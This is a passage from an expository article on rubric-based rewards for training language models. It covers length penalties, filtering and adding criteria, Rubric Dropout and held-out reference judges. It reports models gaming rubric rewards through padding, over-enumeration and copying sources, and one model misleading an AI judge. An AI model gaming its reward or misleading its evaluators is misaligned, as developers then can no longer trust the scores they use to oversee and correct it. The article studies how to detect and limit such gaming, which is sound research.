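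A length penalty can be calculated without a judge. The one in HealthBench Professional discourages filler, but it subtracts only 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, so a model can still gain by adding up to 3,400 characters to meet a criterion worth 10% of the rubric's points. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. Figures in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* imply that the steeper penalty used for HealthBench Hard gave GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged 1,700 characters, a bonus of about 2 points. A model trained on the adjusted score might therefore leave out a useful warning if the warning earned too few points for its length. The report used the adjustment only to compare finished models, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

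### Dropping criteria that judges apply inconsistently

If judges can't agree on whether answers meet a criterion, its points are partly noise. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses several judges' verdicts to estimate how consistently they apply each criterion, then drops criteria that fall below a threshold. The method requires at least three judges but no human ratings.

On the legal work in *JudgmentBench*, filtering the criteria raised the AI judges' agreement with the human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. Han and Kim's rewriting of disputed criteria, by contrast, raised agreement among judges but not with people. Higher agreement on the remaining criteria doesn't show that the total score has become a better measure of legal work, because removing hard questions makes any exam easier to mark consistently. How consistently judges applied a criterion was also only weakly related to how well they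 agreed with the lawyers on it (a correlation of 0.13). The judges remained more generous than people, passing criteria in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47%.

Filtering could also remove criteria that matter most for the best answers. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two AI judges' verdicts on reports from three research systems. The judges agreed least on minor criteria overall, but on reports from the top-ranked system, their agreement on core criteria was particularly low (kappa = 0.31). If *Chasing the Tail* is right that the top of the range matters most, these may be the criteria a training rubric most needs to keep. *CalibratedRubric* measured agreement on finished outputs, so its effect on gaming is unknown.

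### Adding criteria as the model changes

People who write a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the model will learn to do. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore add criteria at every training step. A language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. In one of their examples, a chemistry rubric gives full marks for mentioning that limewater turns milky, even if the answer also includes irrelevant facts. Comparing answers can reveal the irrelevant facts, and some of the new criteria did target such behavior, for example by requiring an answer to avoid "over-enumeration".

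They started with rubrics written by people and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several additions to them.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval win rate | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written criteria only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
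| With criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjustment for length. On the adjusted measure, a fixed list of general criteria did just as well. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria in the rubric are correct, but a language model biased toward long answers may add a criterion that rewards length.

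*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a model that searches the web and writes research reports. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria based on search results, and these criteria stay in place throughout training. As training proceeds, it reads each batch of reports and adds positive criteria for newly found information and negative ones for unwanted behavior, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. To limit the amount of grading, the program keeps only the added criteria on which the reports' scores differ most.

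Adding criteria this way raised average benchmark scores by up to 2 points over the initial criteria alone, and the gap widened as training continued. Shao and colleagues also found that benchmark scores didn't always rise with the training reward, so training with new criteria still needs an outside check.

The rule for keeping criteria could let an old trick return. Once no report copies its sources, the criterion against copying no longer distinguishes between reports, so the program drops it. If copying came back, GPT-4.1 would have to detect it again.

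### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, changes which criteria count without changing their wording. At each training step, a program ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria, often about half. All answers to a given prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Suppose answer A beats answer C by 4 points on a single criterion, and answer B beats C by 1 point on each of four criteria. If dropout hides each criterion independently with a 50% chance, both leads average 2 points, but A's lead disappears half the time and B's only one time in sixteen. Dropout makes the reward for a one-criterion trick less dependable without making it smaller on average. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

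The experiment used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, as the reference judge. Both graded the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In the ordinary medical run, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to as much as 44, which stricter grading by the reference judge wouldn't explain on its own. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

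| Field | Criteria hidden | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout raised the late score by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the gaps remained large. Hiding about 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the late score slightly, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

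The medical gains are hard to tell from chance. Nearly every condition had only one run, but a 4-billion-parameter model had two medical runs with half the criteria hidden. Their late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, and the ordinary run scored 23.2. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes.

Random hiding works less well when a rubric repeats a requirement. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together, which raises that chance to 50%. It improved the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two medical runs with random hiding, and the stronger one beat both runs with Block Dropout.

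### Keeping one check out of training

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, so stopping training near the peak would have helped more. In science, the best score without dropout was 10 points higher than the late average with it. The reason to stop was visible only in the reference judge's score, which fell while the training judge's score rose.

This suggests using the two kinds of score for different purposes. Scores on separate criteria can help developers diagnose problems, as when Xia and colleagues traced one to communication style. People or another judge, working without the training rubric, can check whether the answers are getting better overall. A stronger training judge reduces false credit, and the self-internalization gap can suggest when to stop training, but neither reveals what the rubric leaves out. Rubric-free judges did reveal this in Mahmoud and colleagues'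 experiment, as did the physicians' criteria that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept out of training. No study has yet compared the full combination with other ways of overseeing training.

A check loses some of its value each time developers act on it. Suppose a model's true quality stays the same over 30 evaluations, and each score has a random error of about 1 point. The highest score will be about 2 points above the model's true quality. Developers who use one check to decide when to stop therefore need a different one to measure the final result.

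The same problem arises if developers keep revising a rubric until the model passes the check. RubricArmor's quality judge isn't shown the rubric, but its verdicts determine which faults the rubric will cover. If the judge misses a fault at that stage, it will probably miss the same fault in the trained model, so it can't also serve as an independent check.

If developers use the check as a reward, the model can learn to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* didn't test this with its reference judge, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that training on an overall score can eventually lower quality. Adding the check to the reward may still improve the model for a while, but developers would then need a new check to know when the improvement had stopped.

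An AI judge can be misled even if it wasn't used in training, as Liu and colleagues' model misled GPT-4.1. Blind comparisons by people are a useful safeguard, and a small sample can reveal a large decline. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points. That is enough to detect a model that loses to its untrained version 78% of the time, as the medical model did when Mahmoud and colleagues' judges compared the two without a rubric. Measuring a win rate to within 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons.
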